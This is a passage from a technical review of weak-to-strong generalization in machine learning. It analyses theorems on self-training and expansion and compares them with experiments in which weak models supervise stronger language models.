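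| Chen and colleagues | True feature in separated clusters, misleading feature Gaussian and unrelated to the class | Exponential, as a substitute for entropy | Low average loss and limited use of the misleading feature | Weight on the misleading feature shrinks almost to zero |
| Kumar and colleagues | Two Gaussian clusters that move gradually | Any of several that reward distance from the boundary | Within a distance of 1/4 of the best direction, or about 14° | Best classifier for the final data |
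| Oymak and Gulcu | Two Gaussian clusters | Averaging, or squared error | Better than chance | Exact formula for the new angle |

Frei and colleagues' theorem requires the starting classifier to have a very small error, at most about 0.08% for Gaussian clusters and the logistic loss. If the cluster centers are ten standard deviations apart, a classifier can meet this requirement while pointing 51° away from the best direction. If they are less than about 6.3 standard deviations apart, even the best classifier fails to meet it. The Gaussian version of Chen and colleagues' theorem allows a starting error of at most about 0.8%.

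These limits come from the proofs and are not points where self-training actually starts to fail. Frei and colleagues take the part of the update that points toward the true direction and write it as the value it would have if every self-label were right, minus a correction for the wrong ones. They require a tiny error so that the correction cannot cancel that value. For Gaussian clusters with unlimited data, though, one can calculate this part of the update directly, and it turns any better-than-chance classifier toward the true direction.

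The assumption about the misleading feature matters more. Chen and colleagues assume it is Gaussian, so it has no clusters of its own, and Frei and colleagues allow only one cluster per class. Neither theorem covers the reviews whose lengths cluster at ±3.

The data must also form clusters along the true feature. Oymak and Gulcu prove that if the two classes blend into a single bell-shaped cloud, refitting the self-labels by least squares returns the original direction, so no answer changes. Penalizing large weights or stopping early does improve the classifier in this case, but only because both favor the direction in which the data vary most, which here is the true feature.

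Kumar and colleagues also show that, without the Gaussian assumption, the loss doubles every two steps on some sequences of gradually changing data. Even when the data do not change, a single round of self-training can double the loss.

### From linear models to a pretrained network

These results apply directly to a student that is a linear classifier on a frozen language model, with the model's representation replacing the two review scores. But Burns and colleagues got their main result by fine-tuning the whole network, which changes the representation during training. There is then no fixed angle to track, and Frei and colleagues leave the nonlinear case open.

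Two lessons from linear classifiers carry over to small networks. Linear classifiers need a limit on the length of their weights, so that they cannot simply scale up their logits. They also need rounded labels, since a classifier trained on its own unrounded probabilities already fits them perfectly. In *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), Kumar and colleagues tested both points on handwritten digits rotated gradually from 0° to 60°. Self-training with rounded labels and regularization reached 83.8% accuracy on the most rotated digits. Accuracy was 45.8% without regularization and 44.1% with unrounded labels.

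The effect of entropy minimization on neural networks also depends on the starting point. Chen and colleagues colored digits so that the color matched the digit 95% of the time in the labeled data and was random in the unlabeled data. Minimizing entropy on the unlabeled images raised accuracy from 82% to 91%. When the color matched 97% of the time in the labeled data, the network relied more on color, and the same training lowered its accuracy from 72% to 67%. In another experiment, where hair color was the misleading cue for gender, they kept the labeled examples in the loss during self-training, and accuracy rose from 81% to 88%.

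A pretrained student plausibly starts with features that separate the classes well, which is the favorable case. But the theorems don't give an accuracy above which a language model is safe. That threshold would depend on which other features form clusters in the model's representation and how strongly the first weak labels make the model rely on them.

### Language models that learn from their own confidence

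Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study a more extreme version of self-training, in which a language model improves its answers to open-ended problems without any labels. They call the underlying process sharpening, which moves the model toward the responses it is most certain of. In their main analysis, they measure certainty by the probability the model gives to the whole response.

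Sharpening can help because a model can easily calculate the probability of a given response but can't easily find the most probable one. Suppose a model's most probable solution to a math problem has a probability of 2%. A single attempt will usually miss it, but 150 attempts will include it about 95% of the time. The model can then identify it by its probability and train on it. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of attempts needed depends on the average of one divided by this probability, which is 50 here. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples and scores responses can avoid this dependence.

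The guarantee is that the model learns to give its own most probable response, which may be wrong. In the experiments, choosing the most probable of 50 responses often beat the usual method of picking the most probable word at each step. On one set of math problems, correct responses tended to be more probable than incorrect ones.

This explanation does not apply to the yes-or-no tasks of Burns and colleagues. With two possible answers, the more probable one has a probability of at least one half, and the model can find it without searching. Sharpening each example separately would not change any answer, so any gain must come from examples influencing one another, as in the review example.

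Most of the recent methods use reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward responses more likely. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards low entropy and reports better reasoning without external supervision. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) groups sampled responses by meaning and minimizes the entropy over the groups, so that different wordings of the same answer do not count as uncertainty. Other methods reward agreement with the most common answer among many attempts. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) summarizes their shared premise that a pretrained model's confidence is reliable enough to learn from.

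The reported gains can require very little data. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) trains a model on a single unlabeled example for a few steps and claims results comparable to or better than those from reinforcement learning with large-scale supervision. One example can hardly teach a model new mathematics, so the training presumably changes how the model uses what it already knows.

Majority voting shows why accuracy can rise at first. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on each of 60 problems. On each of another 40, it is right 30% of the time but gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time. Its average accuracy is 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%, but the model now gets the other 40 problems wrong every time.

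If the most common answers stayed the same, accuracy would level off at 60%. In practice it often falls. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that reward confidence or agreement and found that accuracy consistently rose and then fell. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the initial model, not the details of the method. The paper's theory is also based on sharpening, which succeeds if the model's initial confidence matches correctness and fails badly if it does not.

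*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces the decline to wrong majority answers. Their share kept growing before accuracy dropped sharply, which suggests that training on some problems was changing the majority answer on others. Removing the wrong majority answers from training kept accuracy stable. This identifies the cause, but the method can't be used on unlabeled data because it requires knowing the true answers.

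He et al. also found that training on small datasets avoided collapse, even when all of the model's initial preferences were wrong. This is an exception to the idea that a bad start should make things worse. The amount of training on self-made labels seems to matter as well as their accuracy, and Burns et al. trained for only two passes through the data.

### What the weak labels change

The confidence loss keeps the weak labels in the target throughout training, so the student never learns from self-labels alone. Whether this protects the student depends on the supervisor's mistakes.

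In the review example with length clusters at ±3, suppose the targets are one quarter weak labels and three quarters self-labels, the proportions used for the largest students. If the supervisor mislabels a random 20% of reviews, its labels still pull the student toward sentiment. The student can then recover from an initial error of up to about 14%, compared with 10% when it uses only self-labels.

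Suppose the supervisor is now the classifier that points 26° toward length and is wrong on 15.9% of reviews. A student that starts at 15°, with an error of 6.4%, would correct itself if it trained only on its own labels. When it also trains on the weak labels, it moves to 17° after one round and 20° after two. From there its own labels also pull it toward length, and after seven rounds it is wrong on almost half of the reviews.

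## Do language-model representations meet the neighborhood conditions?

The supervisor that relied on length did lasting damage because its mistakes clustered, so that mislabeled positive blurbs were neighbors of one another. Whether a language model faces the same problem depends on which inputs count as neighbors, and the theorems leave that choice open. Lang and colleagues suggest two candidates for text: fluent paraphrases of an input, or points near it in some representation. The choice affects both whether the conditions hold and whether measuring them is informative. Calculations without a named source are original to this report.

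### Which inputs count as neighbors?

Paraphrases are the most natural choice of neighborhood. The acceptable rewordings of a question don't depend on the student, so one can fix them before training. In practice, a language model has to write them, and each one has to be checked to make sure it keeps the original question's label.

The larger difficulty is that a paraphrase connects a wrongly labeled question to a correctly labeled one only if the weak supervisor changes its answer when the wording changes. Under this definition, correction also requires the student to answer consistently across paraphrases. But a small model that hasn't learned that whales are mammals will probably miss the question in every phrasing. All the phrasings then have wrong labels, and a consistent student learns the wrong answer. If only 30% of the mislabeled questions have a correctly labeled paraphrase, c_L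 can be at most 0.3 for any class of students that includes one robustly right on every correctly labeled question. When the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, the tighter bound guarantees improvement for a perfect student only if c_L is above about 0.57.

Different questions can be close together in a frozen embedding, which is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text and that training leaves unchanged. A question about whales may lie near one about dolphins that the supervisor gets right, so gaps in the supervisor's knowledge do not necessarily prevent correction. But distance also reflects topic, length and format, just as the face photographs clustered by person. Researchers also have to choose the embedding and the radius. If they pick the combination that best separates the true classes, good expansion on the same data partly results from that choice.

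The third candidate is the student's own representation, which changes during fine-tuning. It is closest to the mechanism, because the student's predictions on examples it represents similarly change together in training, but it is also the easiest to misuse. In the extreme case, the representation is just the student's final logit. Two examples are then close when the student gives them similar probabilities, so its answers are consistent across neighbors almost by definition. A mislabeled example that the student has corrected is close to correctly labeled examples of its class, while one whose wrong label it has copied is close to examples of the other class. Measured expansion would therefore be high after correction and low after copying, whatever caused the student to correct or copy. Measuring before the student has seen any weak labels avoids this problem, but fine-tuning may then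 move the neighbors apart.

### A supervisor that knows two words

Lang and colleagues measured expansion on IMDb film reviews, using paraphrases as neighbors. Their weak supervisor is a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. It labels about 6% of the reviews. The student is a linear classifier on frozen embeddings from SentenceBERT, a language model fine-tuned to place related sentences close together.

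To estimate c_L, they needed a correctly labeled neighbor for each mislabeled review. One of their examples is a negative review that calls watching the film "an incredible burden", which the rule labels positive. They found its neighbor as follows:

1. A paraphrasing model rewrites the review without using either word, so that watching the film is simply a burden.
2. A classifier trained on true labels checks that the new version is still negative. If it isn't, the model tries again.
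3. GPT-4 rewrites a sentence to include the word that matches the true sentiment, so the burden becomes "horrible" and the rule labels the review correctly.

The estimate of c_L for a given student is the share of these rewritten reviews that the student gets right, divided by the share of ordinary correctly labeled reviews that it gets right. Lang and colleagues trained five students on different random subsets of the data and kept the lowest estimate, along with the worst disagreement and the worst error among the five.

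| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Weak error ε | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion c_L | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Student's disagreement with the weak labels D | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

The bound is the tighter form of their theorem. For positive reviews, c′ = 0.497/(0.67 + 0.497 · 0.33), or about 0.596, and the bound is

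[0.29 − 0.33 · (2 · 0.596 − 1)] / (1 − 2 · 0.596 · 0.33) ≈ 0.37.

This is higher than the supervisor's error, so the theorem guarantees no correction, and the worst student was slightly less accurate than the rule. For negative reviews, the theorem guarantees that the student makes fewer than half as many mistakes as its supervisor, and it did. Average accuracy over the five runs rose from 89.5% to 95.5% on negative reviews. On positive reviews it rose from 67.1% to 69.1%, a change well within the variation between runs.

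Whether the student improved on the rule depended on its representation. Lang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on word counts. It matched the rule's accuracy exactly in both classes and labeled every review with neither word as negative. With SentenceBERT embeddings, the student reached 81.8% accuracy over all the test reviews, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on true labels.

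### How much the measurement can support

The bound and the outcome are not independent, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The student's error is D + ε − 2εb, where b is the share of wrong labels it corrects. If the values in the table come from the same run, b is about 86% for negative reviews and 41% for positive ones, and the student's accuracy on the correctly labeled reviews is 97% and 77%, respectively.

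Multiplying c_L by these accuracies gives the student's accuracy on the rewritten reviews, which is 82% for negative reviews and 38% for positive ones, close to the 86% and 41% for the originals. Estimating c_L is therefore nearly the same as measuring correction on a reworded copy of each review, so a bound computed from the estimate will be close to the true value.

The rewrites contain the word that matches the true sentiment and the originals contain the misleading one, so a student that relied on these words would do far better on the rewrites. The actual student did slightly worse on them. It therefore seems to give a review and its rewrite similar answers, as the theory requires, although similar average performance doesn't prove that the answers match for each review.

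Lang and colleagues left the non-robust share ρ out of the bounds they computed, which can make those bounds too low. A student that copies the rule exactly gets every correctly labeled review right and every rewrite too, so its measured c_L is 1 if all its correct answers count as robust. With D at zero, the formula without ρ puts this student's error on negative reviews at −14%, when it is really 11%. Including ρ prevents this impossible result. For the actual student, the bound on negative reviews stays below the supervisor's error as long as ρ is under about 26%. That seems achievable, but Lang and colleagues do not report ρ.

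Taking the lowest of five estimates could also easily miss the worst case. The theorem needs a c_L that holds for every student in the class, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the exact worst set of examples is intractable. Each of their five students trained on a random 80% of the same data, so any two shared most of their training examples and probably made similar mistakes. Even if the five were independent draws, they would miss a student with very poor expansion 95% of the time if one in a hundred possible students were like that. All five were also trained on the weak labels in the ordinary way, and students trained with the confidence loss could generate other sets of examples.

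Testing only one rewrite per review tends to understate expansion for any particular student, because a student that fails on that rewrite may get one of the review's many other paraphrases right. The limited search, by contrast, tends to overstate the minimum.

The estimates are also subject to sampling error. The 25,000 test reviews include roughly 110 negative and 165 positive ones with wrong labels. If the estimates are based on these, the student's accuracy on the rewrites is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. If accuracy were seven points lower for negative reviews, the bound would be about 7%, still well below the supervisor's 11%. If it were seven points higher for positive reviews, the bound would fall to 31%, and the theorem would then predict a small correction.

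Lang and colleagues prove that expansion can be estimated for a whole class of student models from a large enough sample. The sample size needed depends on the class's complexity, which for linear classifiers grows with the length of the embedding. SentenceBERT embeddings have 768 numbers, and guaranteeing an estimate within 0.1 for every linear classifier on them would take more than 100 million mislabeled reviews. Expansion can therefore be checked in principle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate in an experiment of this size.

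Lang and colleagues also measured expansion in the other direction, from reviews where a student repeats a labeling mistake to correctly labeled reviews. Their adaptation of the theorem by Wei and colleagues requires expansion in this direction. The expansion factor was 0.17 for negative reviews, just above the required 0.12, but 0.32 for positive reviews, below the required 0.49. The adapted theorem therefore covers only the negative reviews. The positive reviews may have fallen short because they tested only one rewrite per review, and Lang and colleagues note that another definition of neighbor might give a different answer.

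Even if we accept the figures, the setting made the neighborhood conditions easier to meet. SentenceBERT was trained to place similar sentences close together, while the base models in the original weak-to-strong experiments were trained only to predict text. Rewording a sentence also usually preserves its sentiment. And a two-word rule changes its answer when a paraphrase replaces one of the words, so almost any of its mistakes can have a correctly labeled neighbor. A small language model fine-tuned on true labels probably makes more of its mistakes because it lacks knowledge, and those mistakes persist when the wording changes.

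### Easy patterns as a bridge to hard ones

A different kind of neighbor could help with such mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) divides examples by the patterns they contain. A weak supervisor can use easy patterns, such as the word "horrible" in a film review. Only the strong student can use hard patterns, such as an argument that the plot makes no sense. Overlap examples contain both kinds of pattern, and the overlap density is their share of the data.

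The supervisor labels overlap examples well because it recognizes the easy pattern in them. The student can learn the hard pattern from these labels and then apply it to hard-only examples, where the supervisor does little better than guessing. The student can therefore correct the supervisor's labels on hard-only examples even if none of them has a correctly labeled paraphrase.

Shin and colleagues turn this into a theorem by adapting one from Lang and colleagues. Their version requires expansion from correctly labeled overlap examples to mislabeled hard-only ones. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 40% of the hard-only examples in a class, c_L between the two groups is 0.8, and a fully robust student agrees with 95% of the correct labels on overlap examples. The student must then correct at least 0.8 · 95% = 76% of the wrong hard-only labels, which is 30.4% of the hard-only examples. If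 it disagrees with the supervisor on 35% of the hard-only examples in total, at most 4.6% can be new mistakes. Adding the 9.6% where it may have copied the supervisor's wrong label gives an error of at most 14.2%.

The theorem assumes this expansion, and the experiments test a consequence of it, that students should do better when more of their training examples overlap. Shin and colleagues used the half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 19 language datasets, most of which also appear in the original weak-to-strong experiments. They trained a linear classifier on the student's frozen representation instead of fine-tuning the whole model.

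No dataset marks which examples overlap, so they had to detect the overlap examples themselves. They treated the examples on which the supervisor was least confident as hard-only. Among the rest, they counted an example as overlap if its last-layer activations were similar enough to those of at least one hard-only example, and as easy-only otherwise. For each dataset, they then built training sets of a fixed size in which the share of overlap examples ranged from 0% to 100%.

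Accuracy generally rose with the overlap share. On some datasets the student approached the accuracy of one trained on true labels, on others it barely beat the supervisor, and on a few it did worse than the supervisor. Shin and colleagues attribute the worse results to too few overlap examples or unreliable detection of them.

This fits the theory, but more accurate labels would be a simpler explanation. The supervisor is confident on overlap examples by construction, so their labels are probably more accurate. They replace a mixture of easy-only and hard-only examples. According to the reported counts, hard-only examples make up more than half of that mixture on 15 of the 19 datasets, and 90% on a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. If the supervisor is wrong on 10% of the examples it is confident about and 40% of the others, moving from no overlap to full overlap on that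 dataset would cut the share of wrong labels from 37% to 10%. Accuracy would then rise even if similarity to hard examples had no effect.

A fairer test would compare overlap examples with the same number of easy-only ones, because the supervisor is confident about both. Shin and colleagues ran this comparison on simulated data with separate easy and hard features. Adding overlap examples improved accuracy on hard-only examples, while adding easy-only examples didn't. The simulation confirms that the mechanism works when the data have this structure, but it didn't test whether Llama 3's activations have it.

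The detected overlap varies widely between datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Detected overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Polarity | Is a product review positive? | 77% |
| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 72% |
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive? | 63% |
| SciQ | Is this the right answer to a science question? | 46% |
| ANLI | Does one text follow from another? | 28% |
| PAWS | Do two similar sentences mean the same thing? | 13% |

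Sentiment is again near the top. The low figure for PAWS partly reflects the supervisor's lack of confidence, since about half of the examples count as hard-only. But PAWS also challenges the idea that similar inputs should get the same answer.

### Neighbors with opposite answers

PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. For example, "The dog chased the cat" means the same as "The cat was chased by the dog" but not the same as "The cat chased the dog." These two pairs have opposite labels, but an embedding that mainly reflects which words appear would put them close together. A student that gave both pairs the same answer would be wrong about one.

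In principle, paraphrases avoid this, because rewording either sentence without changing its meaning preserves the label. But a paraphrasing model that confuses the dog with the cat will produce neighbors from the wrong class. PAWS tests the ability to tell these cases apart, so the generator has to be good at the task before its paraphrases can serve as evidence about it.

For CoLA, paraphrases don't work as neighbors even with a perfect generator, because a fluent paraphrase of an ungrammatical sentence is grammatical and so has a different label. If half of the examples are ungrammatical, the separation error μ is about 50%, far above the 4.2% at which the guarantee by Wei and colleagues no longer holds. Yet CoLA has one of the highest shares of detected overlap. An example can have useful neighbors in a model's activations and none among its paraphrases, so a measurement under one definition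 is weak evidence about the other.

The most common difficulty comes from the question-answer pairs that Burns and colleagues made from multiple-choice questions. For each question, the pair with the right answer has nearly the same text as the pairs with wrong answers but the opposite label.

In a crude embedding, a wrong answer can be closer to the original text than a paraphrase is. Suppose the embedding averages one vector per word, and the vectors for different words have length 1 and are perpendicular. Replacing k words in a text of n words then moves the embedding by √(2k)/n. For a 30-word question with a one-word answer, switching to a wrong answer moves it by 0.046, while rewording five words of the question moves it by 0.102, so any radius large enough to include the paraphrase also includes the wrong answer.

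A language model's representation is much better than a word average, and its representation of a question paired with a candidate answer may well encode whether the answer fits. If so, right and wrong pairs could be far apart despite sharing nearly all their words. But whether the model encodes this has to be checked for each task. The tendency of language models to place similar texts together isn't evidence for it, because here the similar texts belong to different classes.

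The relaxed notion of robustness helps only if an example's neighbors rarely belong to a different class. Suppose a tenth of each example's neighbors are wrong answers to the same question. A student that gets everything right then classifies 10% of each example's neighbors differently from the example itself, so it isn't 1%-robust on any example and the theorem doesn't cover it.

One can restore separation by counting two inputs as neighbors only if they reword the same question and keep the same candidate answer. This definition is reasonable and requires knowledge of the task's format but no labels. However, it removes the connections between different questions, which offer the best chance of correcting mistakes that persist across phrasings.

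### When the representation moves

Fine-tuning the whole network adds another complication, because expansion fails for any class that contains an exact copy of the supervisor and is weakened even by a partial copy.

Suppose one student in the class is robustly right on 80% of the correctly labeled examples but copies 70% of the supervisor's mistakes. This student gives the same answer to an example it is robustly right on and to that example's neighbors, so none of the copied mistakes can be among those neighbors. The 80% can have neighbors among at most the other 30% of the mislabeled examples, so c_L is at most 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. This limit applies to the guarantee for every student in the class, including those that copy no mistakes.

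For a network with enough capacity, the size of the class therefore depends on when training stops. Naive students lose part of their early gain as they fit the supervisor's errors. Suppose a student is robustly right on 90% of the correctly labeled examples throughout training, but copies 40% of the supervisor's mistakes halfway through and 70% by the end. The limit on c_L falls from 0.67 to 0.33, although the data and the supervisor's labels haven't changed. If the confidence loss prevents the later copying, its students could have a higher c_L than naive students. This would be compatible with the theorem, but the theorem wouldn't explain why the loss prevents copying.

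Burns and colleagues provide some evidence about how fine-tuning on weak labels changes a model's representation. They used true labels to train linear probes, which are linear classifiers on a model's final activations. Averaged over several language tasks, accuracy was 72% for a probe on the pretrained model, 78% for a probe on a model first fine-tuned on weak labels, and 82% for a whole model fine-tuned on true labels.

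Weak fine-tuning therefore closed six points of the ten-point gap between the probe and full fine-tuning. Although some of the labels were wrong, training on them made the true classes easier to separate with a linear boundary. If the student had only reorganized its representation around the supervisor's answers, we would expect a smaller gain or none. Because fine-tuning changed the representation, neighborhoods measured in the pretrained model's final layer are not the ones the student ends up with. Shin and colleagues defend their use of linear probes on the grounds that Burns and colleagues often found similar patterns with probes and full fine-tuning. But patterns across tasks can be similar even when accuracy differs by ten points, and the neighborhood conditions concern the representation that produces this difference.

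The probes don't measure expansion either. A linear probe can separate two classes perfectly even when every example's nearest neighbor belongs to the other class. For example, suppose the positives and negatives form two long parallel rows, and the rows are closer together than the points within each row. A linear probe gets every point right, but any radius large enough to connect two positives also connects positives to negatives. The 78% probe was also trained on true labels, so it shows what information the student's representation contains, while the student's own answers come from a final layer trained on weak labels.

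The supervisor's mistakes can also become easier to separate. Burns and colleagues suggest that their strong models may lack features for imitating a smaller model's errors, and that future models may represent human behavior, including human errors, much more clearly. Features that represent the supervisor's errors would group the mistakes together, as a direction that tracks the supervisor's shortcut does for a linear classifier. The same texts and labels could then satisfy the expansion condition for GPT-4 and violate it for a more capable successor.

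## Do the predictions match where the loss helps and hurts?

Lang and colleagues measured expansion only for linear classifiers on frozen embeddings, so the neighborhood conditions remain unchecked for fully fine-tuned students like GPT-4. We can still compare the theories with the pattern of results. The theorems only limit how large the student's error can be, so a student with a smaller error than the limit doesn't refute them. The informative cases are those where the mechanism behind a theorem should make the confidence loss help more or less. The calculations below are ours unless we cite a source.

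### The gain outside OpenAI

Experiments with openly available models mostly confirm that the loss helps, but the gains are much smaller than the 55 points of PGR for the most extreme pair in the original study. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* reports results on SciQ, the science questions, for five supervisors with 0.8 to 1.4 billion parameters and a student, Qwen-7B, with 7.7 billion. The confidence loss raised the student's accuracy under every supervisor, by 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points, with an average gain of 2 points. The average PGR rose from 0.52 to 0.63. Each figure is an average of three runs, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.5 points. The smallest gain could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why accuracy rose under all five supervisors.

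The same paper also tested the loss on text generation. Llama-2-7B had to extract details, such as restaurant names, from requests to a home assistant. With the loss, its score fell under four of the five supervisors, and the average change was close to zero.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trained Qwen-14B with two supervisors, GPT-2 and the more accurate Qwen-1.8B. The tasks were SciQ, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense questions about a short text). In the table, "lead" is the plainly fine-tuned student's accuracy minus its supervisor's.

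| Supervisor and task | Supervisor's accuracy | Lead of plain student | Change from confidence loss | PGR, plain → confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7% | 13.2 points | +4.3 points | 46% → 61% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2% | 4.8 | +1.4 | 21% → 27% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8% | 4.3 | +1.4 | 45% → 59% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1% | 2.2 | 0.0 | 21% → 21% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9% | 1.9 | +1.7 | 18% → 33% |
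| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9% | 1.0 | −3.7 | 4% → −11% |

The loss helped in four of the six cases, made no difference in one, and left the student less accurate than its supervisor in another. The paper gives no measure of variation between runs. SciQ has only 1,000 test examples, so a change of 1.4 points there could easily be due to chance.

The comparison also included an adaptive version of the loss, which Guo and colleagues developed for vision models in 2024. It adjusts to the discrepancy between soft and hard labels. On these language tasks it did worse than plain fine-tuning in four of the six cases, including all three with GPT-2 as the supervisor.

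Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, mainly recommend a different loss, reverse KL divergence, but they also tested the confidence loss on the GPT-2 family. Their students learned to pick the more harmless of two responses from 4,000 weakly labeled pairs. Over three runs, the confidence loss improved accuracy slightly. Because their batches were small, they set the self-weight λ to only 0.2 to limit noise from the self-labels. With that weight and a threshold of 0.5, a disagreement is stable only if the weak label lies between 0.375 and 0.625. The loss could therefore preserve disagreements only where the supervisor was nearly undecided, so a slight gain is about what one would expect.

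EleutherAI used the half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise Llama 3 8B on 21 language datasets. Students given plain training consistently beat their supervisor. Of the modifications EleutherAI tried, only a logarithmic version of the confidence loss showed "possible signs of consistently improving generalization".

### Weak supervisors and large students

The guarantee by Wei and colleagues covers a smaller share of the supervisor's mistakes as the supervisor gets worse. If actual gains followed this pattern, the confidence loss would help most with good supervisors. But Burns and colleagues found that the loss helped most when the weakest supervisor taught the largest student, and that it slightly hurt small students.

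PGR compares the student's gain with the gap between supervisor and ceiling, while the theorem compares it with the supervisor's error. When the results from *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* are converted to the theorem's measure, the mismatch remains on SciQ and CosmosQA. On SciQ, students trained with the confidence loss made 50% fewer mistakes than their GPT-2 supervisor and 35% fewer than Qwen-1.8B, although GPT-2 was wrong more than twice as often. On CosmosQA, the reductions were 19% and 11%. Only BoolQ follows the order the theorem predicts, with students making 17% fewer mistakes than Qwen-1.8B but 8% more than GPT-2.

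A defender of the theory could reply that larger students have better expansion, which makes up for the worse labels. This is possible if the neighbors are nearby points in the student's own representation, but not if they are paraphrases or other transformations of the input, because c_W then depends only on the data.

The reply also raises a problem for the theorem by Lang and colleagues, whose c_L has to hold for every student in the class. If a large network can represent everything that a small one can, its class includes the small one's, so its c_L can't be higher. To make c_L grow with size, one has to restrict the class to the students that training reaches, and assume that training a larger network reaches fewer students that copy the supervisor.

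No experiment has measured how expansion changes with model size. Lang and colleagues estimated it for one embedding model, and Shin and colleagues detected overlap examples for one student. The closest evidence is indirect. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less often with their supervisor's mistakes, even though they had more capacity to fit them. c_L can be higher when a student copies fewer mistakes. But expansion should explain why students copy fewer mistakes, so that result can't also serve as a measurement of expansion.

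On chess puzzles with plain fine-tuning, larger students had lower PGR than smaller ones under the same supervisor, so larger students do not always correct more. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but it could exceed 40% when the gap between student and supervisor was small.

A simpler account starts from how often the student is right when it disagrees with its supervisor. In a yes-or-no task, each disagreement is either a correction or a new mistake. If the student disagrees on a share D of the examples and its accuracy exceeds the supervisor's by L, the share of disagreements on which it is right is

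1/2 + L/(2D).

If the student and supervisor disagree on 25% of examples (D = 25%), a student that is 1 point more accurate than the supervisor is right in 52% of disagreements, and one that is 13 points more accurate is right in 76%. When the student's lead is small, its self-labels are therefore barely better than chance on the examples where the two disagree. Self-labels also discard the supervisor's information about how certain each label is, which could explain why small students got slightly worse.

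The table fits this account fairly well. The largest lead goes with the largest gain, and the smallest lead goes with the only clear drop in accuracy. Random variation in the plain student's accuracy would tend to produce the opposite pattern, since an unluckily low score reduces the lead and exaggerates the gain. But there are only six cases, and the five SciQ experiments with Qwen-7B can't add much because their leads are all between 9 and 11 points.

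*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* comes closer to a direct test, because its method uses self-labels only where they are likely to be right. An extra output of the student estimates the probability that the student can answer a question correctly, and the self-label replaces the weak label only if this probability is above 80%. Students trained this way beat those trained with the ordinary confidence loss in all six cases. On BoolQ with GPT-2, the ordinary loss lowered the score by 3.7 points, while the selective method raised it by 2.8.

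Part of this improvement comes from training the extra output on true labels from a separate set of science questions. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, a control that received the same extra training but did not use it to select labels matched or beat the confidence loss on all three tasks. The full method added another 0.6 to 1.6 points.

The size pattern therefore fits the theorems about entropy minimization better than those about neighborhoods. In the entropy minimization theorems, the outcome depends on how good the initial classifier is. However, the largest students also had a higher weight λ, which makes their disagreements more stable, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from λ.

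Burns and colleagues also tried training only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor labeled most confidently. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. The change happens to fall near an error rate of one third, above which the theorem by Wei and colleagues no longer applies. A more ordinary explanation is that discarding at least four fifths of the data is worthwhile only if most of it is very bad.

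### Consistency across rephrasings

The neighborhood theorems rely on the student giving similar inputs the same answer, so training for consistency ought to help. Burns and colleagues had the student model rephrase each input and added a loss term that rewarded it for making the same prediction on both versions. They found no improvement on a selected subset of the language tasks.

This was a preliminary test. They did not fully tune the method or report how large an improvement they could have missed. They also kept GPT-4 out of most method development, so smaller models probably wrote the paraphrases. A bad paraphrase can change the right answer, and a student that treats it as equivalent learns a mistake.

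Even a perfect test might have found no effect, because paraphrases can't correct mistakes that the supervisor makes in every phrasing. Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 30% of questions, and 90% of those mistakes occur in every phrasing. Consistency across paraphrases can then correct at most 3% of all questions, and a student with plain fine-tuning may already have corrected most of these. The negative result is therefore evidence against paraphrases as the source of the large gains, but much weaker evidence about neighborhoods that connect different questions in the student's representation.

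Two other experiments come closer to testing neighborhoods of that kind. EleutherAI relabeled examples with a nearest-neighbor probe, which classifies an example by the labels of those closest to it in a model's activations. If most mislabeled examples had correctly labeled neighbors, this should have produced better training labels. The results of EleutherAI's probe experiments were generally negative. However, a student that already generalizes across neighbors during plain training would gain little from relabeling the examples beforehand.

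*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also includes a method that smooths labels across neighbors. The new label is 90% the original weak label and 10% an average over the batch, weighted by similarity in the student's last layer. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, smoothing alone did about as well as the confidence loss:

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
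| Confidence loss | 89.5% | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| Smoothed weak labels | 89.9% | 82.3% | 81.4% |

This support for the neighborhood theory is weaker than it first appears, because averaging in the neighbors with a weight of 10% can reverse a label only if the original lies between 0.44 and 0.56. A wrong label of 0.1 rises to 0.19 at most, even if every neighbor disagrees with it. The gains of 1 to 2 points on SciQ and BoolQ are therefore unlikely to come mainly from neighbors reversing wrong labels, and they may be partly chance, because they have no error bars.

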